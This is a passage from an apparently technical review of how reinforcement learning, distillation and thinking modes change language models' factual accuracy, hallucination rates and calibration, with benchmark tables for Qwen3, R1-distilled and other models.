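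Both RL stages also raised the English score, by 10.4 and 5.2 points, and the two versions tested right after SFT scored lowest. Alone, the English results would suggest that SFT lowers accuracy and RL restores it, but the last RL stage lowered Chinese accuracy by 3.2 points from the highest score of any version. That stage's harmlessness training may have made the model decline more questions, but the table doesn't show how many it declined.

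Yang and colleagues provide a better-controlled test of RL as a method, although their models did not reason. They applied RL to three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they told to answer factual questions without a chain of thought. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so memorizing the training answers would not help.

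RL raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. On TriviaQA, RL raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points, while SFT changed it by between −1.2 and +2.8 points. No method made much difference on SimpleQA, where the models answered at most about 5% of questions correctly.

RL improves recall substantially when it rewards correct facts, so it does not inherently damage recall. The subject matter of the reward is therefore a plausible reason for the losses in models like DeepMath-Zero. To confirm this, researchers would have to use the same RL procedure to train one copy of a model on mathematics questions and another on factual questions. Yang and colleagues' reward gave no credit for declining to answer, so some of their gains may come from more guessing, which would also produce more false answers.

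### Calibration and changes inside the models

Yao and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. They suspected that RL alone and distillation alone damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure confidence, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, took the most common one as the model's answer, and counted how many of the ten agreed with it. If eight of ten samples give "Egypt", the model's confidence in "Egypt" is 80%. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the questions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

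ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of questions in group *b* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

For the same four reasoning models, they also measured how much training had changed the base model's parameters, averaging the absolute change over all of them.

| Reasoning model | Training route | Change in TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | Average parameter change (× 0.01) |
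|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | +2.7 points | 0.146 → 0.120 | 1.1529 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL alone | −20.1 points | 0.114 → 0.156 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen3-14B | distillation | +1.7 points | 0.110 → 0.183 | 0.1590 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distillation | −5.7 points | 0.112 → 0.127 | 0.3374 |

As Yao and colleagues expected, calibration improved in the model trained with SFT and then RL and worsened in the other three. But changes in calibration did not match changes in accuracy. Qwen3-14B had the largest increase in ECE even though it answered more TriviaQA questions correctly than its base model, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost almost six points of accuracy and its ECE rose only slightly. The table includes only one model for each of the two RL routes, which is too few to establish that the route determines calibration. Measured confidence also depends on how much randomness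 the sampling settings allow, and those settings differed slightly between models.

The parameter changes are evidence against a common explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. If forgetting were the cause, the models whose parameters changed most should have lost the most accuracy. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, but its accuracy rose while DeepMath-Zero's fell by 20 points. Yao and colleagues make this argument in their discussion, but their conclusion suggests that the smaller changes under RL alone and distillation may explain the hallucinations. Four models from different families are too few to support that suggestion. An average can also hide a large change in a few important parameters. Still, it is hard to believe that such slight changes erased a large share of DeepMath-Zero's knowledge.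 More likely, training changed how the model approaches questions.

Yao and colleagues' last piece of evidence is doubtful. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity at the end of a question to predict whether its answer will be right. An accurate probe would show that the model still carries information about its own uncertainty. They report that the probe's accuracy rose for models trained with SFT and then RL and fell sharply for the others, for example from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero.

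The probe figures for DeepMath-Zero are the same as its accuracy figures on TriviaQA. Four of the five pairs in the probe table match the TriviaQA accuracies to the decimal, as does one figure in the fifth pair. The numbers are also implausible for a probe. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "incorrect" would score about 84.5%. The reported figure is 15.5%, the score for always predicting "correct". Whether the cause is a copying error or a probe that learned nothing, the table does not show that these models lost information about their uncertainty.

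### Li and Ng's measurements

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report a larger and more uniform effect. They compared six pairs of models: R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same size. The reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair. All of their baselines were instruction-tuned, unlike most of those Yao and colleagues used.

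Li and Ng's benchmarks, however, do not measure closed-book recall the way SimpleQA does. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. For both, the model writes an answer, and another model judges whether it is truthful. In the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, the model must pick the correct one of two candidate answers to a question. The rates below are 100% minus the scores Li and Ng list.

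| Instruction-tuned → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0% → 54.8% | 29.4% → 48.2% | 40.9% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% → 93.1% | 61.6% → 88.4% | 68.0% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6% → 91.2% | 63.3% → 85.4% | 87.8% → 95.4% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41.0% → 37.6% | 37.4% → 29.8% | 46.9% → 44.0% |

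On HaluEval, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was wrong 88.4% of the time, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time, so ignorance can't explain the result. Either the model systematically preferred the false answer or, more probably, it often failed to give a verdict that the scoring could use. The instructions required the final answer between special tags, and Li and Ng's review of R1's errors includes a category for incomplete output. The two smaller instruction-tuned models also did worse than chance. These scores therefore depend on both knowledge and the ability to follow the test's instructions, and distillation may have harmed instruction-following more than knowledge.

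The last row of the table comes from Li and Ng's later results, not from their comparison of six pairs. In those results, o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. R1's higher hallucination rates are harder to dismiss, since R1 and V3 are large models that can follow instructions. But R1 beat V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA in Yao and colleagues' test. The same training seems to have helped R1 recall facts but made it worse at avoiding misconceptions or choosing between two given answers.

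### Could reinforcement learning itself cause hallucination?

Li and Ng offer a mathematical argument that it could. They consider one question, to which the model gives a correct answer with probability *p*. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward is simply *p*. RL adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, called the policy gradient. The training program cannot calculate this direction exactly, so it samples an answer *y* and uses the estimate

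*g* = reward × ∇ log π(*y*)

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to *y*, and ∇ log π(*y*) is the change in the parameters that would make *y* more likely.

When a model rarely answers correctly, its training updates are noisy. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so the gradient estimate is zero with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. With probability *p* it is a vector of some length *L*. Its mean therefore has length *pL*, and its variance is *pL*² − (*pL*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)*L*². By Li and Ng's own formula, then, the variance is greatest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero with *p*, although they say it is extremely high when *p* is small. The noise relative to the mean, √((1 − *p*)/*p*), does grow as *p* falls. The typical deviation equals the mean at *p* = 0.5 and is about ten times as large as the mean at *p* = 0.01. At such a low *p*,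 most samples leave the model unchanged and an occasional one changes it sharply. Li and Ng conclude that training becomes unstable.

A model has to keep trying different answers to find a correct one that it rarely gives. Li and Ng assume that training must keep the probability of every unexplored answer above some minimum ε. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible answers, must then also stay above a minimum. A model that spreads its probability widely will more often produce something false. This conclusion depends on the assumed minimum ε, which successful exploration would need but RL programs don't actually enforce.

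If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, every reward is 0, so the estimated gradient is 0 and training does not correct the error. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, though they concede that it is strictly a minimum, since any increase in the probability of a correct answer would raise the expected reward. The model stays there only because it never samples a correct answer to learn from.

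The algebra is mostly sound, but it explains little of what Li and Ng measured. Four of their six reasoning models are distilled and had no RL, and the distilled models have some of the highest hallucination rates. The argument also concerns questions used in training. R1-Zero and DeepMath-Zero trained on problems in subjects such as mathematics, and the three steps don't show how noisy updates on an equation would change an answer about a birthplace. Getting stuck can explain why an error the model made before training survives, but not why hallucination increases.

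Yang and colleagues' experiment tests the argument more directly, because it applied a 1-or-0 reward to factual questions. Training only on questions for which 128 samples had contained no correct answer produced about 83% of the full improvement. If rare correct answers made training harmful, these questions should have been the worst ones to train on. RL also moved probability away from scattered alternatives and towards the correct answer, which is the opposite of the lasting randomness that Li and Ng describe. On SimpleQA, where correct answers were rarest, accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction, so the lack of signal kept the models from learning but did them little harm.

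One of Li and Ng's broader points still holds despite these objections. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize false statements in the reasoning trace. Their remedy also uses RL but rewards true statements within the trace, and it raised both mathematics and truthfulness scores.

### A stricter test

The authors of the October 2026 survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* set out what it would take to show that better reasoning comes at the cost of factual reliability. Their test looks at one specified change to a model, such as a particular kind of training, and compares the model with and without it. Let Δ*R* be the resulting change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, with higher values better for both. The change has a joint adverse effect if

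Δ*R* > δ<sub>R</sub> and Δ*F* < −δ<sub>F</sub>

The margins δ<sub>R</sub> and δ<sub>F</sub> are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, and researchers must choose them before seeing the results. For example, if both margins are two points, a model that gains 15 points in mathematics would meet the criterion if it also lost five points on SimpleQA and both changes exceeded their margins after allowing for statistical uncertainty. A one-point loss on SimpleQA would be too small.

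The two versions being compared must also differ only in the change under study. In a study of training, both have to start from the same base model and share every other training choice. In a study of thinking at answer time, the weights and all other settings have to stay fixed. In either case, both versions must answer the same questions and have the same graders. Neither the label "reasoning model" nor a longer trace is evidence that a model reasons better, so researchers have to measure reasoning separately.

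The survey's authors checked 58 sources, 34 from their main collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from further searches. None passed. Even when they dropped the requirements for margins and statistical uncertainty, none did. The reasons differ from study to study:

- Yao and colleagues compared whole training recipes and did not measure reasoning separately.
- Chen and colleagues' comparison of long answers involved different models that also wrote in different amounts of detail.
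- Wang and colleagues used one set of weights with thinking on and off, but they did not measure reasoning ability, and the two modes had different prompts and sampling settings.
- Zhao and colleagues varied how long models think, which is not the same as how well they reason.

According to the survey, a failure to meet the criterion "does not establish absence of harm". The result describes how researchers have designed and reported their studies. A harmful effect could be common and still be missing from the 58 sources, because hardly anyone has run the experiment that would detect it.

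The survey's objection that everything varies at once is somewhat too harsh on Yao and colleagues, because it applies mainly to comparisons between training routes. Each RL-only model started from the base model that Yao and colleagues compared it with, so those pairs come fairly close to isolating one RL run. However, the comparisons lack a measurement of reasoning under the same conditions, matching prompts, and a count of unfinished answers. The survey is also slightly inaccurate in describing most RL-only and distilled models as declining on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, since only four of the eight did in Yao and colleagues' figures.

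The survey proposes a decisive experiment to test the hypothesis that rewards push models to answer when they should decline. Researchers would randomly assign copies of one checkpoint to different reward schemes, keep the data, computing budget and algorithm the same, and repeat each run several times. They would then count false answers, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

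Some of the models for a smaller version of this experiment already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the Olmo 3 family, which includes four models made by applying RL directly to the same base model, each with a different reward: mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture. Each used about 105,000 prompts. Testing all four and the base model on SimpleQA, with abstentions and unfinished answers counted separately, would show whether the kind of task rewarded affects factual recall. The family's Think and Instruct models are less suitable for comparing reasoning with instruction tuning, because the SFT for Instruct started from a checkpoint that had already learned to write reasoning traces.

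## What changes on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and HotpotQA when the same model thinks first?

Both modes of a hybrid model use the same weights, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the reasoning trace or something else that changes with it, such as the prompt template or sampling settings.

On general-knowledge questions, thinking usually raises accuracy, by a few points in small Qwen3 models and by much more in some others. Many answers also change from right to wrong, and nobody has yet measured how many of those changes are due to chance.

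### Non-thinking mode is not an instruction-tuned model

Reasoning training also affects how a hybrid model answers with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B's thinking block was empty, but it reasoned in its answers, which were about a third longer than Qwen2.5-7B's and contained words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times. Qwen2.5-7B's answers contained no such words.

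The same team then trained one copy of a base model on examples with and without thinking (the hybrid) and another copy only on examples without thinking. With thinking off, the hybrid scored 77.4% on MATH500 and the other copy 53.1%, and the hybrid's answers were about seven times as long.

Such leakage makes thinking look less useful than it is, because the non-thinking score already includes some reasoning. It is probably a smaller problem on factual questions. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer, with any reasoning mode switched off. Their figures imply that about 27% of replies to school mathematics problems contained a reasoning step, compared with about 7% of replies to HotpotQA questions. The models had the relevant Wikipedia passages for HotpotQA,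 so a closed-book test could give a different figure.

A hybrid model's non-thinking mode may also be worse than a dedicated instruction-tuned model. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports that on questions with numeric answers, Qwen3 models without thinking were clearly less accurate than the previous generation's instruction-tuned models, and suggests that hybrid training may have weakened the non-thinking mode. If so, part of the gain from thinking would only make up for that loss.

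### Qwen3 on six benchmarks

The fullest results with thinking on and off for TriviaQA, NQ-Open and HotpotQA come from a different group, Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland. They tested the released versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B before applying their proposed training method. They used Qwen3-32B to check each answer against the reference.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, off → on | Gain (points) | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Gain (points) |
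|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39.79% → 46.12% | 6.33 | 52.18% → 56.42% | 4.24 |
| NQ-Open | 29.50% → 32.94% | 3.44 | 38.64% → 39.94% | 1.30 |
| HotpotQA | 27.86% → 30.64% | 2.78 | 33.13% → 35.84% | 2.71 |
| PopQA | 17.07% → 19.05% | 1.98 | 22.13% → 23.71% | 1.58 |
| SimpleQA | 3.74% → 3.98% | 0.24 | 4.16% → 5.04% | 0.88 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 3.80% → 4.10% | 0.30 | 4.10% → 4.60% | 0.50 |

Thinking raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons. On SimpleQA Verified, however, the gains were only three and five questions out of 1,000, because these small models have stored too few of the answers for thinking to help much.

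Thinking first raised both models' scores most on TriviaQA. Scores rose less on HotpotQA, although its questions need two facts and so seem better suited to step-by-step thinking. Part of the difference comes from the starting scores. Relative to its score without thinking, Qwen3-8B improved by about 8% on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Qwen3-4B's relative gain was still larger on TriviaQA, at 16% compared with 10% on HotpotQA.

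The reasoning traces that came with these gains were long for such short questions. Qwen3-8B averaged about 1,090 tokens per TriviaQA question and 1,270 per NQ-Open question, including the final answer.

### Recovered and overturned answers

Per 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's results were roughly as follows:

| | Right with thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without thinking** | 447 | 75 (overturned) |
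| **Wrong without thinking** | 117 (recovered) | 361 |

With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B's answers changed from wrong to right on 11.74% of all questions and from right to wrong on 7.50%, a net gain of 4.24 points. Thinking corrected about a quarter of the answers that were wrong without it, but about one in seven of the answers that were right without it became wrong.

Wang and colleagues give the example "Christmas Island is administered by which country?" The model correctly answered "Australia" without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom".

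They published the same breakdown for NQ-Open, PopQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not for HotpotQA.

| Test | Model | Recovered | Overturned | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen3-4B | 8.95% | 5.51% | 3.44 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 9.42% | 8.12% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 5.07% | 3.10% | 1.97 |
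| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 7.07% | 4.56% | 2.51 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 8.04% | 1.03% | 7.01 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 5.99% | 0.88% | 5.11 |

When Qwen3-8B thought first, almost as many of its NQ-Open answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On GSM8K, where intermediate steps lead to the answer, changes from wrong to right outnumbered the reverse by nearly seven to one.

Qwen3-8B's gain on PopQA is 2.51 points here but 1.58 in the main six-benchmark table, because the two thinking scores differ by almost a point. The paper does not explain the difference.

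Wang and colleagues call the overturned answers "thinking-induced hallucination", but their data don't fully support that label. They counted "not attempted" as wrong, so in some of these cases the model may have thought and then said it didn't know.

### How many of these changes are due to chance?

Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same model in the same mode can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Some answers would therefore change between runs with and without thinking even if thinking had no effect.

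Suppose that a model answers a particular question correctly with probability *p*<sub>N</sub> without thinking and *p*<sub>T</sub> with it. If researchers take one answer from each mode, the expected shares are

recovered = average of (1 − *p*<sub>N</sub>) × *p*<sub>T</sub>

overturned = average of *p*<sub>N</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>)

The difference between the two shares is the average of *p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>N</sub>. Random changes therefore tend to cancel out in the net gain, but they inflate both shares. If thinking had no effect, and the model had a 50% chance of being right on each of 30% of the questions and was always right or always wrong on the rest, chance alone would overturn 7.5% of the answers, the same share that Qwen3-8B overturned on TriviaQA.

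The obvious control is to run each mode twice and count how many answers change between runs. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs on the factual benchmarks, although they sampled 16 answers per problem in their mathematics tests. The two modes also used slightly different sampling settings, as Qwen's developers recommend.

Their training data provide an indirect check. To find useful examples, they sampled six answers with thinking and six without for each of 76,523 TriviaQA training questions. For Qwen3-4B, they kept a question if all six answers were right with thinking and all six were wrong without it, or if non-thinking mode gave at least five more right answers than thinking mode. This filter kept 5,660 questions, compared with the at most about 260 that would have passed by chance if the mode made no difference to any question.

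Switching modes consistently changed the result on 5,660 questions. The paper does not report how many of these favored non-thinking mode, so the number of right answers that thinking reliably makes wrong is still unknown.

The net gains are better supported, at least on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues earlier measured a rise from 61.1% to 65.1% for Qwen3-32B, and the Maryland group found a rise from 61.2% to 65.1% for the same model. The smallest NQ-Open gain, for Qwen3-8B, is less certain. Of the 3,610 questions, thinking turned about 340 wrong answers right and about 293 right answers wrong. If thinking had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time.

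Two studies from Google Research and the Technion reduce sampling noise by taking many answers per question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers per question with thinking and 100 without. Thinking raised the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions, a set of single-fact questions built from templates. Both gains are too large for sampling noise to explain.

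Another experiment tested whether the model works better in thinking mode only because its training favored that mode. It kept thinking mode on but replaced the trace with the phrase "Let me think." Repeating the phrase to match the original trace's length helped more than using it once, but less than the real trace. The gain therefore depends on the trace, not just on the mode setting.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each question about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions about it. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed this test on 26–34% of the facts without thinking and on 11–12% with it. Models trained to think also gave right answers more consistently across samples when thinking was on, which is evidence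 that thinking does more than make answers more random.

### Other models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found larger gains than the Maryland group in two of the three models they tested both with and without thinking. To score each response, a language model extracted a single answer, and a program checked whether that answer contained a reference answer.

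| Model | TriviaQA, off → on | Natural Questions, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% |

As with Qwen3, trivia questions gained more than questions from Google searches. The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because Ma and Hewitt turned thinking off by forcing an empty thinking block. Olmo-3-7B-Think and the distilled model are dedicated reasoning models rather than hybrids, so an empty block is unusual input for them and may lower their scores. With an empty block, GPT-OSS-20B's score on a mathematics test fell from 80.9% to 25.9%. The drop on TriviaQA could reflect both the missing reasoning trace and the unusual input.

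At least one study, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), seems to disagree. It tested Qwen3 models with and without thinking and found that thinking had negligible benefits for knowledge recall at every difficulty level. But its recall category mixed factual questions with spotting unanswerable questions and finding facts in long documents, neither of which tests closed-book recall. The factual questions appear to come from SimpleQA, where the Maryland group also found almost no gain for small Qwen3 models. *OptimalThinkingBench* found little evidence that thinking made Qwen3 less accurate on its set of simple questions. These results are compatible with a modest gain on easier benchmarks such as TriviaQA.

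### What happens to false answers

None of the results so far for TriviaQA, NQ-Open or HotpotQA count abstentions separately, so they don't show how thinking changed the hallucination rate.

Zhao and colleagues did separate them, for six models on two other benchmarks, using 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions often require several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" "On" means the lowest thinking setting they tested, and "off" means minimal reasoning effort for the two GPT-5 models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

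| Test | Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Unanswered, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
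| SimpleQA | Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% | 75.0% → 19.7% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 mini | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% | 16.1% → 22.1% |
| FRAMES | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 58.0% → 41.3% |
| FRAMES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4% → 52.8% | 42.0% → 37.1% | 7.6% → 10.1% |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-8B | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% | 27.4% → 45.6% |
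| FRAMES | Qwen3-14B | 8.6% → 18.3% | 37.0% → 34.1% | 54.4% → 47.6% |

On SimpleQA, thinking lowered the hallucination rate of four models and raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 improved most clearly. With thinking, it answered more questions, got twice as many right and gave fewer false answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more right, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell slightly, from about 70% to 68%. It gave more false answers almost entirely because it answered more questions.

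With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by half a point, or four questions, which could easily be chance. But its hallucination rate fell by 47 points, because it declined two-thirds of the questions. The Maryland group also found little change in this model's SimpleQA accuracy, and their figures could hide a similar shift.

That caution depends on the prompt as well as on thinking. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Without this instruction, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of SimpleQA questions even with thinking on. They never gave the instruction to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in the reported results, because it had made both models decline over 80% of questions. Claude's prompt also told it to use its whole token budget when thinking was on but not when it was off, so its results are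 the least controlled of the six.

### Questions that need more than one fact

On FRAMES, thinking roughly doubled the accuracy of both Qwen3 models, while their accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its questions break down into sub-questions. Qwen3 models answered the separate sub-questions about equally well with or without thinking, but did significantly better on the full questions with thinking. Both results suggest that thinking helps a model combine facts it can already recall.

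HotpotQA does not fit this pattern so well, since its gains were smaller than TriviaQA's. The SimpleQA Verified questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps do not fit it well either. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that these questions gained more than the simple ones, although each label had fewer than about a hundred questions and the estimates were imprecise.

The HotpotQA result is less surprising if thinking mainly helps the model recall individual facts. As an illustration, if every question needed two independent facts and the model always combined them correctly, Qwen3-8B's score of 33.1% without thinking would imply a 57.6% chance of recalling each fact. Raising that chance by only 2.3 points would produce the observed score of 35.8% with thinking, even if the model got no better at combining facts.

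Ariel and colleagues tested the combining step more directly by supplying the passages, so the models did not have to recall anything. Asking for step-by-step reasoning then raised HotpotQA accuracy by a median of only 0.7 points. They used prompted reasoning rather than a trained thinking mode, so the comparison is indirect. Still, the small gain suggests that combining two facts is seldom the main difficulty on HotpotQA, and that most of the closed-book gain comes from recalling the facts.

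## How does the effect vary with model size?

On TriviaQA, thinking adds fewer points to the scores of large Qwen3 models than to those of small ones, because the large models make fewer mistakes without thinking and so have fewer to correct. On harder questions, the gain from thinking grows with model size. Models distilled from R1 follow neither pattern.

### Five sizes of Qwen3

Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on TriviaQA in five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Every percentage below is a share of all questions.

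| Model | Wrong in both modes | Recovered | Overturned | Right in both modes | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.98% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 19.32% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.06% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 33.96% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.08% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 44.68% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.43% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 52.36% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.60% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 54.92% | 4.0 |

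Thinking overturns a smaller share of right answers in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-1.7B. Without thinking, Qwen3-1.7B is right on 5.38% + 19.32% = 24.70% of the questions, and thinking overturns 5.38 / 24.70 = 21.8% of those right answers. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives 6.27 / 61.19 = 10.2%. As a share of all questions, thinking overturns slightly more right answers in the 32B model (6.27%) than in the 1.7B model (5.38%), but the 32B model has far more right answers without thinking.

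| Model | Right without thinking | Share of right answers overturned | Share of wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.7% | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8% | 14.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1% | 11.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.2% | 10.2% | 26.3% |

By both measures thinking becomes more reliable at every step up in size. The net gain still shrinks, because it depends on how many answers of each kind there are:

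net gain = (share wrong × recovery rate) − (share right × overturning rate)

Thinking adds 6.9 points to Qwen3-1.7B's score (75.3 × 0.164 − 24.7 × 0.218) and about 4 points to Qwen3-32B's (38.8 × 0.263 − 61.2 × 0.102). With Qwen3-32B's two rates (0.263 and 0.102), Qwen3-1.7B would gain about 17 points from thinking, while the reverse swap would lower Qwen3-32B's score by about 7.

Some of the apparent improvement in reliability may be due to chance, since a small model's right answers are more likely to be lucky ones that it wouldn't repeat on a second attempt in either mode. The repeated samples in Wang and colleagues' training data are better evidence. To collect about 5,700 questions on which the modes clearly differed, they had to set a looser standard for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B. They explain that the gap between modes becomes less extreme as the model gets stronger.

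The small rise in net gain from 14B to 32B may not be due to size, because Qwen3-32B got its two modes through a different training process from the smaller models. The series shows how accuracy changes with size, but not how the hallucination rate does.

### Harder questions reverse the trend

The same models give a different picture on PopQA, with its many obscure subjects.

| Model | NQ-Open, right without thinking | NQ-Open, net gain (points) | PopQA, right without thinking | PopQA, net gain (points) |
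|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 4.1 | 14.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 3.4 | 17.1% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 1.3 | 22.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.9% | 1.1 | 25.8% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.0% | 2.0 | 26.9% | 2.7 |

The pattern on NQ-Open is roughly the same as on TriviaQA. With 3,610 questions, the one-point difference between the 14B and 32B models could easily be due to chance. On PopQA, thinking helps the largest model most and doesn't help the smallest at all. With about 14,000 questions, that difference is too big to be due to chance.

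Whether thinking helps small or large models more depends on how hard the test is for them. On PopQA, the larger model gains more. Thinking corrects 4.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers and 9.7% of Qwen3-32B's, while the share of right answers it overturns falls from 27% to 16%. These better rates raise the 32B model's net gain because it gets only 27% of PopQA right without thinking, which leaves many errors to correct. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the 32B model already answers 92% correctly without thinking, and the net gain drops from 14.9 points at 1.7B to 3.9 at 32B.

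### Distilled models

Distilled models are compared before and after reasoning training, rather than with thinking on and off. The list below gives the five that Yao and colleagues tested, in order of size, with each model's change in accuracy from its base model in points.

| Distilled model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −16.0 | −3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −5.7 | +0.1 |
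| Qwen3-14B | +1.7 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | +1.1 | −5.0 |

Among the four models distilled from R1, the loss in TriviaQA accuracy shrinks steadily as model size increases, and becomes a small gain at 70B. Differences in starting accuracy cannot explain this trend, because the 8B, 14B and 32B base models all started at 63% or 64%. Larger models seem to tolerate this kind of training better.

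The evidence that larger models fare better is thin. The R1-distilled series has only two sizes from each of two model families, and its smallest and largest models are Llama models from different releases. Within each family, the larger model does better on TriviaQA. But Qwen3-14B, which was distilled from Qwen's flagship models rather than from R1, gained 1.7 points, while the R1-distilled model of the same size lost 5.7. That 7.4-point difference is larger than the difference between the 14B and 70B models distilled from R1. On SimpleQA there is no trend in favor of larger models, and the 70B model lost the most points.

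### Small models trained on factual reasoning

*Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025) seems to contradict these losses. It concludes that, among eight instruction-tuned models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, the smallest ones benefited most.

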